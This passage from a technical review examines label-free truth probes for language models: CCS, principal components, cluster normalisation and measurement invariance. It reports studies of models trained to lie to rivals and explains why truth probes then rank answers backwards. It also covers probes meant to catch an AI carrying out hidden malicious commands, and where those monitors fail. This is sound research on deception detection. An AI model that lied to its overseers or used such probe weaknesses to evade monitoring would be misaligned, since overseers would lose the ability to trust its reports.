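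The eigenvalues show how many directions fit well. For Amazon reviews, Schouten and Bloem found one eigenvalue well above the rest. For COPA, a set of questions about the more likely cause or effect of an event, they found two. CCS scored a median of 55 percent on COPA when it used activations from the answer word. Schouten and Bloem read the texts with the most extreme scores on the top eigenvector and found that it separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. After a host serves dinner, for example, "his guests went hungry" scored at one end and "his guests were gracious" at the other. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time, slightly more than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

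COPA is nearly a real case of the example in which $v$ is longer than $u$. The researchers could tell from the eigenvalues that there were two candidates, but they had to read the texts to recognise sentiment and check the answers to recognise truth.

They also applied the method to city statements in four versions, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". They found three directions in Llama-2-7b: one separated true sentences from false ones, another tracked whether the sentence would be true without its "not", and a third tracked the "not" itself. A linear probe could not compute truth from the other two features, but truth has its own direction in this model.

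### Twenty accurate probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. Roger ran CCS 20 times, each time forcing the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The tests used two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly across the 20 runs. With UnifiedQA and a probe trained on all the datasets together, the first direction scored 92 percent and the second 91. Mixtures of the directions often did well too. Roger concludes that there are many truth-like features and that choosing among them takes at least 20 bits of information.

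However, twenty directions need not be twenty features. Suppose an activation has two entries and each contains a copy of $t$, so that $u = (1, 1)$ and there is no rival. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and both give perfect answers. If CCS returns (1, 0.5), the perpendicular direction (−0.5, 1) still gives a score of $0.5t$. Only removing $u$ itself would remove all of $t$.

Roger removed the direction that joins the average false text to the average true one, which takes labels to find. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50 percent accuracy, so all 20 directions must have depended to some extent on the one removed. Repeated runs on the same dataset also found roughly similar directions, at least where accuracy was high. Roger considers even a cosine similarity of 0.4 fairly large, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity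 of about 0.03. But 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so directions that count as similar can still be far apart.

Burns replied that the number of directions matters less than how many of them sort the texts differently. That seems the right question, but it can be only partly settled by measuring accuracy. Two probes that are right on 92 and 91 percent of the same questions must agree on at least 83 percent of them. They could disagree on the other 17 percent, which may include the questions where the model's belief differs from something else a probe might track.

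Roger found that untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75 percent on some easy datasets, after the usual choice of the better reading. Random directions would also average 75 percent in the two-feature example, since half of them fall in a cone for $t$ or its reversal and score 100 percent, while the rest score 50. The match is a coincidence, but 50 percent is clearly too low a baseline for CCS. Roger also found that trained probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on new questions, when a probe that gives every text a score of 0.4 has a loss of exactly 0.2. These trained probes often scored both halves of a new pair as true, or both as false, and still got most answers right, so their accuracy on new questions cannot have come from obeying the consistency rule there.

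### Features that recur across training runs

If many solutions fit equally well, runs that start from different random seeds should reach different solutions. Researchers have tested this on a larger scale with sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions, called features, and rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Favoring solutions that use few features per activation is similar to the older idea of simple structure in factor analysis.

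*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a usual way to compare two runs, which is to match their features one to one and ignore the sign of the similarity. This allows for the differences in order and sign that ICA leaves open. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much larger differences. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of what the model truly uses.

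Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and counted how often each feature reappeared. About half of the features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. But each run divided that region into different features.

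To show that rotation could cause this, they built artificial data with known features. Eighty features had directions spread over all 32 dimensions, and another 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the autoencoders did recover the plane itself. They add that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

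Recurrence also depends on the selection rule. An older type of autoencoder penalises the total size of the weights in the sum. On the same layer, 81 percent of its features were stable, but it reproduced the activations less accurately at a similar level of sparsity. A rule can even give the same wrong answer every time, as varimax does when it returns $t+a$ and $t-a$ in the example where the mixtures have the simplest loadings.

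Recurrence has some value as a test of whether a direction reflects something in the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatically written feature descriptions could still score well. A truth probe whose answers change with the seed is therefore suspect, but one whose answers stay the same could still be tracking Alice's opinion, which recurs just as reliably if its vector is the longer one.

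## What do these methods find when truth competes with another feature?

Whether a label-free probe finds truth or a rival such as Alice's opinion depends on which stands out more in the activations, and only experiments can show which does in a real model. In most of these experiments, researchers add a feature to the prompts at random, so it is unrelated to the right answers. They then score the probe against both the right answers and the added feature. A probe that follows one completely scores about 50 percent on the other.

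### Random words and a stated opinion

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues ran five such experiments on three models: T5-11B, which was also in the 2022 evaluation; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with extra training in following instructions; and Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters. They tested CCS, the top principal component, and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. They fitted CCS from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

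The first experiment used film reviews followed by "the sentiment of this example is positive" or "negative". With Chinchilla, all the label-free methods classified the reviews well. The researchers then ended half the prompts with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent. The principal component and k-means now separated Banana from Shed, and many of the CCS runs did so with 100 percent accuracy.

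This is puzzling at first, because both halves of a pair end in the same added word, so a feature that records only the word cannot give them opposite scores. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Models seem to represent some combinations of features along directions of their own. One such combination is present when "positive" occurs with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and absent in the other two cases. It does flip between the halves of a pair. If $r_i$ is 1 for Banana and −1 for Shed, the pair differences after mean subtraction are

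$$d_i = t_i\,u + r_i\,w$$

which has the same form as the earlier example with truth and Alice's opinion. The vector $w$ is probably long here because the probes read the activation at the last token, and the last token is now the random word.

Few real datasets contain anything like Banana and Shed, so the second experiment used a more natural competing feature. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, followed by the question "What do you think?" With Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the sentiment of the review badly. A single mention of the opinion was enough to produce this effect with Chinchilla and T5-11B. With T5-FLAN-XXL it took several mentions, and even with five, some CCS runs found truth and others found Alice's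 opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the probe may not represent anyone's opinion. Every prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, in Alice's sentence and at the end, and the two words match in only one prompt of each pair. A probe that detects matching words would therefore give the same scores as one that detects agreement with Alice. The experiment shows that the methods missed the sentiment, but not that they found a belief the model attributes to Alice. Having Alice say that she loved or hated the film would help separate the two explanations.

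The competing feature was not always the strongest. When the researchers added random words to questions about the topic of a text, the top principal component in Chinchilla still tracked the right answer, and the second tracked the random word.

### An opinion that Alice never states

In the third experiment, Alice's opinion had to be inferred from the prompt. Each prompt showed her choosing between two topics for several short texts. She answered correctly except when a text was about a company, and the prompt explained that she avoids saying "company" because she dislikes capitalism. The last text in each prompt had no answer from her, and half of these final texts were about companies.

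With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies while classifying the other texts well. Matching words can't explain this result. The principal component and k-means stayed accurate, though a plot of the activations showed that Alice's opinion was also clearly present. Every method stayed accurate with T5-FLAN-XXL.

It is debatable which answer a truth probe should give here, because the prompt ends with "Alice says" and a choice. When the text is about a company, a wrong choice makes the sentence true as a report of what Alice says. A CCS run that matched Alice's answers may therefore have classified the whole sentence correctly instead of classifying the topic. Either way, runs that differed only in their random starting point produced different readings of the same prompts.

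Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with Mistral-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters. None of their CCS runs followed Alice, and the top principal component classified the company texts with 100 percent accuracy. The model's own answers did follow Alice. Their accuracy on company texts fell from 96 to 39 percent when the prompt described her dislike of capitalism. A label-free probe therefore found the right answer while the model's output gave a character's answer, which is what CCS was meant to do. Laurito and colleagues think the difference is most likely due to size, since a larger model may represent Alice's opinion more clearly.

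### The wording of the prompt and the choice of method

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added no competing feature and instead compared three prompts for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" prompt described a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions. With Chinchilla, the label-free methods did poorly on the default prompt and better on the other two. The differences were less systematic in the other models, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance.

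Laurito and colleagues found too much variation between runs on TruthfulQA to draw a conclusion, and they considered many of its questions ambiguous. On CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, the effect was clear in Mistral-7B. The top principal component scored 66 percent with the default prompt and 79 percent with each of the other two prompts. A probe trained with labels scored 81 percent with all three. This suggests that the information was equally available with every prompt and that the wording changed how much it stood out.

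The fifth experiment measured how often CCS and the top principal component give the same answer to a question. They agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the consistency rule contributes little to CCS. This is weak evidence, because any two reasonable methods tend to fail on the same hard questions. Two methods that are each right 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of questions if their errors were independent, but they would agree on every question if they failed on exactly the same ones, even if the methods were quite different. The experiments on the separate losses, described earlier, test the rule's contribution more directly.

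### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy called cluster normalisation, which extends the mean subtraction in CCS. It has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. Whatever flips between the halves cancels, so the average should contain no trace of truth. It does contain what the halves share, such as the word "Banana".
2. Group the averages into clusters of similar ones. The clustering algorithm decides how many there are.
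3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same for the "No" activations. Both are also rescaled. Then train CCS or find the top principal component as usual.

In the formula for $d_i$, $r_i$ is $1$ for every pair in the Banana cluster and $-1$ for every pair in the Shed cluster. If half the reviews in each cluster are positive, the mean difference is $w$ in the Banana cluster and $-w$ in the Shed cluster, and subtracting each cluster's own mean leaves $t_i\,u$. Ordinary normalisation fails because it subtracts the mean over the whole dataset, where $w$ and $-w$ average to zero.

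The table gives the accuracy on sentiment with Mistral-7B when the prompts contain a rival.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, ordinary normalisation | 53 | 56 |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
| Top component, ordinary normalisation | 51 | 68 |
| Top component, cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Probe trained with labels | 94 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation also helped on average across six models of up to about 8 billion parameters, but it made results worse for Phi-2 when the prompts contained Alice's opinion. Alice's opinion was a weaker distraction than in the 2023 experiments. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS runs on Mistral-7B predicted sentiment with near-chance accuracy, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion instead.

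The method can only remove a competing feature that is constant within a cluster, and Alice's unstated opinion about companies varies within one. Suppose the clustering separates the texts about companies from the others. Alice is always wrong about companies, so $a_i = -t_i$ in that cluster. Her answers there are still half yes and half no, so their mean is zero and subtracting it leaves them unchanged. The same would apply to any character whose answers vary from question to question in a way the clusters do not capture. Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates, and the method made no difference to the results with the three prompts.

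Cluster normalisation can also remove the truth signal. If Alice is right nine times in ten, then the correct answer is yes for nine in ten questions in the cluster where she says yes. Subtracting that cluster's mean weakens the signal, as it does in any unbalanced dataset. The signal would disappear altogether if the averages in the first step contained information about truth. They could for questions such as "Is this claim true?", because both halves of the pair contain the claim, and the model may already represent whether it is true before reaching the last word. Laurito and colleagues assume that the averages contain no such information, which they say seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

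### Competing features in more realistic tasks

Canavan and colleagues ran the broadest test so far in 2026. They compared about eight methods, some of which only prompt the model and read its answer, on tasks meant to resemble those for which developers would need label-free methods. The "easy task" in the table is a set of labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

| Method | Labels used in training | How it works |
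|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | none | compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers |
| Bootstrapped prompting | none | does the same after showing the model examples that it labelled itself in earlier rounds |
| CCS | none | finds a direction with the CCS loss |
| Top component | none | finds the direction along which pair differences vary most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | easy task | trains an ordinary probe on the easy task and applies it to the hard one |
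| CCS with easy labels | easy task | minimises a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and the error on the easy one |
| Consensus ensemble | none | adds up many directions, reversing any that disagrees with the sum so far on most examples |
| Easy-weighted ensemble | easy task | adds up many directions, giving more weight to those that do well on the easy task |

The ensembles combined 128 or 256 random directions or principal components. They allow for the possibility that truth is one of the prominent features even if it isn't the most prominent. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the researchers used the layer where CCS did best on an unmodified dataset and used the correct answers to choose the sign of each label-free probe.

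The first dataset consisted of school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct. One version of the prompt added "a professor said the answer is", followed by the result of one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This addition lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation marks to one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and rewriting one solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

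The professor names a number, while the contrast pair ends in "True" or "False", so the probe can't follow the professor simply by checking whether two words match. This removes the main doubt about the second experiment with Alice. However, the professor's remark may change what the model believes. Llama 3.1 8B had to judge the solutions without writing out any reasoning, so it was often in a similar position to a person who can't work out the answer at a glance and has good reason to trust a professor. Even a probe that measured the model's belief perfectly might then lose accuracy.

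The second dataset, LIAR, contains statements by politicians and other public figures. Each statement has an accuracy rating from fact-checkers and a label for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better. This was true even of the easy-to-hard probe, which had been trained on true and false statements about numbers.

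Canavan and colleagues conclude that political leaning is more salient than factual correctness. The result may also arise because an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the facts needed to check many of these claims. A reader can usually tell from the wording which political side a remark about taxes comes from, but needs the figures to check it. If the model has no belief about a claim, even a perfect belief probe would find nothing, and the method would pick up some other feature instead.

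Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the results on the third dataset. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, which people have labelled as toxic or not and as sexually explicit or not. Recognising sexually explicit language doesn't require outside facts. But when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

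Only one kind of method succeeded with each of the two natural rival features, and it was a different kind each time. The accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the ensembles of principal components avoided the rival on LIAR but not on Civil Comments. A researcher without labels would not know which kind of method to trust on a third dataset. The consensus ensemble has a weakness here, since its directions can agree on a rival as easily as on truth.

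Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation on the mathematics problems with the professor's remark, but it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top component. This may be because the professor names a different number in each prompt, so the prompts don't fall into two obvious groups as they do with Banana and Shed.

### When most of the answers are the same

Mean subtraction forces the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts to have the same average score. This suits a balanced dataset, where half of the texts in each group are true. But if 99 percent of the claims are true, an accurate probe should score nearly all the "Yes" texts high and nearly all the "No" texts low, which the subtraction makes impossible.

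The earlier examples with nine yes answers in ten are one case of a general formula for how much of the truth signal is left. If a share $p$ of the answers is yes and $t_i$ is again 1 or −1, subtracting the mean turns $t_i$ into $2(1-p)$ for yes and $-2p$ for no, with variance

$$4p(1-p)$$

The variance of the truth label, coded as +1 or −1, is 1 for a balanced set, 0.04 when 99 percent of the answers are yes, and 0 when all are. At 99 percent, the truth vector has to be about five times as long as that of a competing balanced feature for the top component to align with truth.

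Imbalance matters because an obvious use for such probes is to detect rare events, such as an AI system breaking rules. Canavan and colleagues tested this with Ctrl-Z, a collection of computer sessions in which GPT-4o mini carried out a task in a sequence of ten commands. In the malicious sessions, the model also had instructions to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The researchers trained the probes on sets in which 50, 99 or 100 percent of the sessions were safe. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe session scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

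When 99 or 100 percent of the sessions were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. That probe is trained only on the easy task, not on the unbalanced set. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it reached only 0.67, whereas CCS trained on a balanced set reached 0.75. Scores were low even on balanced sets, which the post attributes to salient features such as answer length.

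Some of these scores may still be too high. According to an appendix, 58 percent of the safe sessions contain at least one command written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious sessions do. A probe could therefore do better than chance at identifying safe sessions by detecting the weaker model's commands rather than malice.

On the mathematics problems, training sets with only correct solutions made CCS and the top component perform much worse, as expected. But training sets with only incorrect solutions didn't hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising, and the formula can't explain it because it gives zero variance in both cases. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more than correct ones in how strongly the model represents them as wrong. Subtracting the mean would then leave differences of degree along the truth direction, which a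 two-valued $t_i$ doesn't allow for.

### Questions without a definite answer

A good truth score should be near the middle when the model has no answer or when there is none to have. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what people or governments ought to do, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They gave the mixture to Llama 3.1 70B. The scores for the solutions should be very high or very low, and those for the political claims should be in between. Their measure of this is

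$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics, $P$ for those on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their means. If the mathematics scores are 1 and −1 in equal numbers and every political claim scores 0, the measure is 1. If the political claims also score 1 and −1 in equal numbers, it is 0.5. If a probe simply gives all the mathematics one score and all the politics another, it is 0.

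Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no method without labels for these tasks reached a relative confidence of 60 percent. CCS separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct, with about the same confidence as in mathematics.

Overconfidence is to be expected in CCS because its confidence loss encourages the probe to give confident answers even on questions where the model may have no opinion. The mixture of mathematics and political claims is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and it made the source of a question unusually easy to detect.

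### How far the evidence reaches

Experimenters inserted the random words, Alice and the professor. These cases show that a stronger feature can displace truth, but not how often this happens in ordinary data. Features that were already in the texts are better evidence: political leaning, toxicity, and the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant outcomes that Schouten and Bloem found in COPA. However, Canavan and colleagues chose their datasets because they expected a competing feature to be present.

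In many ordinary datasets, truth or the right answer is salient enough for these methods to find, as in the five on which Schouten and Bloem found CCS reliable. On their other four datasets, CCS's average accuracy ranged from 54 to 79 percent when it used activations from the answer word. Three of the five easy datasets consist of short, uniform statements that vary in little besides truth, which probably helps. Label-free probes are needed most for long, varied texts on difficult subjects, where other features are more likely to compete with truth and the model represents truth less well.

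Larger models may make the problem worse or better. Chinchilla seems to have represented Alice's unstated opinion more clearly than Mistral-7B did, but larger models also contain more knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* found that its method, which chooses labels that predict one another, did somewhat worse than training on TruthfulQA's answer key with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about equally well with a 70-billion-parameter one. Truth competes with popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and the method found truth. This is the best evidence that stronger models could make the problem less severe, but it comes from a different method, which can also reproduce the opinions of people in different countries, as described earlier.

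Researchers have tested CCS mostly on fairly small models. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* applied it to models of up to 9 billion parameters and found higher accuracy in the larger ones. Accuracy here meant how well the scores separated harmful statements, such as racist stereotypes, from safe ones. The harmful statements are also false, so a probe for offensive content could do as well as a probe for belief.

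Two studies from 2026 used newer models or more realistic characters, but trained their probes with labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. Truth was therefore still present, at least as a copy of the number stated in the prompt. The first probe missed it despite correct labels, because the true answer in every training example was also the answer the model was supposed to give.

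The other study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), compared a truth probe with a probe for what people believed in a character's era. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, much like $u$ and $v$ in the earlier example. This suggests that a model can represent truth and a character's beliefs separately, but it does not show which of them a search without labels would find first.

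## Does a probe measure the same thing in a new context?

A truth probe is most useful on texts unlike the ones researchers fitted it to, but it can fail badly on them. Jayabahu's probe, fitted to conversations with allies, ranked conversations with rivals almost perfectly backwards. Psychologists run a similar risk when they give a test to a group other than the one they built it for. If the new group scores lower, its members may have less of the tested ability, or the test may work differently for them. A test that works the same way in every group has measurement invariance.

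### Four levels of invariance

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write it as

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $X$ stands for the test scores, $\xi$ for the latent variable, $g$ for the group and $F$ for the distribution. The groups may differ in ability. But people of equal ability must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should read a language model's score on a human personality test as a personality without checking this first.

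The full definition is hard to test. As Sočan (2026) explains in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, psychologists usually test parts of it in a series of increasingly strict models. They start from a factor model in which each group can have its own numbers:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j^{g} + \lambda_j^{g}\,\xi_i + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of person $i$ on item $j$, and $\lambda_j^g$ is the item's loading in group $g$. The intercept $\tau_j^g$ is the average score on the item among people in that group whose factor value is zero, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the remainder. There are four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

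- **Configural:** the same items depend on the same factors in every group.
- **Metric:** the loadings are equal.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are equal.
- **Strict:** the remainders have equal variances.

Suppose pupils at two schools take a vocabulary test with three items, and every loading is 1. At school A the intercepts are all 5. At school B they are 5, 5 and 3, because the third item uses dialect words that B's pupils rarely hear. If average ability is zero at both schools, the mean totals are 15 and 13, and the whole difference comes from the third item. Even if B's pupils were better by half a unit of ability on average, their mean total would be 13 + 3 × 0.5 = 14.5, so they would still look worse than A's pupils.

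Unequal loadings would also distort the comparison. If the third item had a loading of 0 at school B, a unit of ability would add three points to the total at A but only two at B.

Meredith pointed out that unequal remainders matter when someone uses the scores to select people. Suppose applicants' ability should earn them 15 points and the cut-off is 19. If the remainders in the total are normally distributed, about 2 percent of these applicants will pass by chance when the standard deviation is 2, and 16 percent when it is 4.

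### The same levels for a truth probe

For a probe, the groups are contexts, such as prompts, personas, topics or checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). The items are the entries of the activation. Let $t$ be 1 if the model believes a text and −1 if it disbelieves it, and suppose that the activation in context $g$ is

$$\phi = \mu_g + t\,v_g + e$$

The vector $\mu_g$ contains the intercepts, $v_g$ contains the loadings, and $e$ is everything else. A probe with direction $\theta$ and offset $b$ then gives the text this score, before any squeezing into the range from 0 to 1:

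$$\theta^\top\phi + b = (\theta^\top\mu_g + b) + (\theta^\top v_g)\,t + \theta^\top e$$

So the probe's score has its own intercept and loading in each context.

| Level | What must hold for the activations | What a researcher can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | some truth direction exists in every context | fit a separate probe in each context |
| Metric | the truth vector $v_g$ is the same in every context | compare the gap between true and false texts across contexts |
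| Scalar | the baseline $\mu_g$ is the same too | use one threshold everywhere |
| Strict | the scores also scatter equally | expect the same error rates everywhere |

A fixed probe can work under weaker conditions than this. If a context shifts the activations perpendicular to $\theta$, the probe's scores don't change. The probe also still tends to rank believed texts above disbelieved ones in any context where $\theta^\top v_g$ is positive, even if the size of $\theta^\top v_g$ varies between contexts.

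Most studies of transfer report AUROC, which measures only how well a probe ranks true texts above false ones. Suppose true texts score 1 and false ones −1 under one prompt, but 5 and 3 under another. The AUROC is 1 in both cases. But a threshold of zero, which is perfect for the first prompt, would classify every text as true under the second.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to activations from chat conversations, which are formatted differently. The probe still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. But its scores had a different baseline in the chats, so the paper reports differences between scores instead of absolute values. In Llama, the ranking carried over only at deeper layers and fell to chance at layers 24 to 30.

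### What subtracting the mean removes

Researchers often avoid the problem of baselines by subtracting each context's mean activation. With bars for averages within a context, this gives

$$\phi - \bar\phi_g = (t - \bar t_g)\,v_g + (e - \bar e_g)$$

Subtracting the baseline $\mu_g$ makes the baselines equal in all contexts. The remaining data can show whether the truth vectors agree, but not whether one threshold would have worked in every context without the subtraction.

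In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) centred the activations separately for every format and topic, because they wanted to study the direction alone. They point out that their probe therefore can't judge a single new conversation. One conversation has no group mean to subtract, so a user would need to find the right centring another way or train an offset for each format.

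The subtraction also removes $\bar t_g$, the average belief. If a prompt led the model to disbelieve every statement in a set, the centred activations would look as though the model had no view on any of them. Cluster normalisation has the same problem.

### Two labels that agree on the fitting data

A probe's ranking may be perfect in one context and fail in the next. This happened in Jayabahu's game, where Gemma-2-9B learned to report a secret number truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. The model answers with a letter, and each prompt sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always stands for the same number.

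A probe fitted only to conversations with allies can't distinguish the true number from the answer the game prescribes, because the two labels are identical there. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to one. It scored 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

The probe detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly with both allies and rivals, but its loading on truth changes sign between them. Invariance is always relative to some variable, and the fitting data could not show which variable the probe measured.

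When Jayabahu added rival conversations labelled with the true number, the two labels no longer matched, and AUROC on held-out rival conversations rose to 1.000 in all three training runs. Results were similar for four other models or training recipes that produced near-constant lying to rivals. Probes fitted only to ally conversations scored at most 0.056, while those fitted to both kinds scored 1.000.

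Aliasing doesn't always reverse a probe's ranking. Two models learned to tell rivals the same number whatever the truth, and in those models the ally-fitted probes ranked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In several other models, the ranking was reversed at the final layer but correct at an earlier one. The later layers may be preparing the model's answer, though the experiments don't establish this.

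The remedy needs labelled examples of the model lying, and a developer who has not yet caught a model lying may have none. The comparison was also uneven, because the mixed probes were fitted on about 700 examples and the ally-fitted probes on about 350. The two labels are identical in ally conversations, so adding more of these conversations could not have separated the labels, but it might still have changed the probe. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels rather than from using more examples.

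Jayabahu considers the most important limit to be that the probe may only be reading a copy of the number in the prompt. In a variant of the game, the model had to infer the number by comparing two quantities, such as how many items two queues held. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated number was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model reliably lied to rivals in this variant. All the experiments use short games with one-letter or one-digit answers, and they don't show that aliasing caused the probe failures others have published.

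### Refitting a probe or keeping it fixed

To compare contexts, a researcher can fit a new probe in each one or apply the same probe to all of them. Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of an instruction to lie to rivals. The model's weights were the same throughout.

When Jayabahu fitted a new probe to the ally conversations for each wording, the AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under one wording and frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14, so the low scores alone don't show that some wordings make the model hide or reverse the truth. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, though both had been 100 percent accurate on held-out conversations with allies.

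The refitted probes' scores did not track the model's behaviour either. Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, about 80 percent, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The aliasing problem recurs with each refit, so each probe may measure a different mixture of truth and prescribed answer. Comparing their scores is like comparing schools' results on a psychological test after writing a new scoring key for each school.

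Freezing the probe removes this source of variation, but it can also hide a real change in the activations. The AUROC of a direction fitted on prompts that stated the number fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the number, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results. If the frozen probe fails and a well-identified refit succeeds, the activations still contain the information, but along another direction. If both probes rely on aliased labels, a disagreement between them is weak evidence about the model.

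### Negation

Negation is a simpler test, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement without changing its subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used it to test Azaria and Mitchell's method, training small neural networks on LLaMA 30B's activations for labelled statements. Probes trained on other topics classified scientific facts with 81 to 83 percent accuracy, depending on the layer, but negated facts with only 37 to 41 percent.

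Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53 and 60 percent, which is still poor for probes trained on the same facts without "not". They conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

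CCS did no better. Each of its contrast pairs consisted of a plain sentence and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Its loss was low, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect "not". This happened even though each group had been normalized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

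Subtracting the means rules out such a labelling only for a linear probe. The probe in these figures had a hidden layer, and a nonlinear probe can use other differences between the groups. For example, one group might take the values 1 and −1 equally often, while the other takes the value 2 a fifth of the time and −0.5 otherwise. Both groups have mean zero and standard deviation one, but they are still easy to tell apart because they have no values in common.

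Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain the failure of the labelled probes with two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of the activations is

$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

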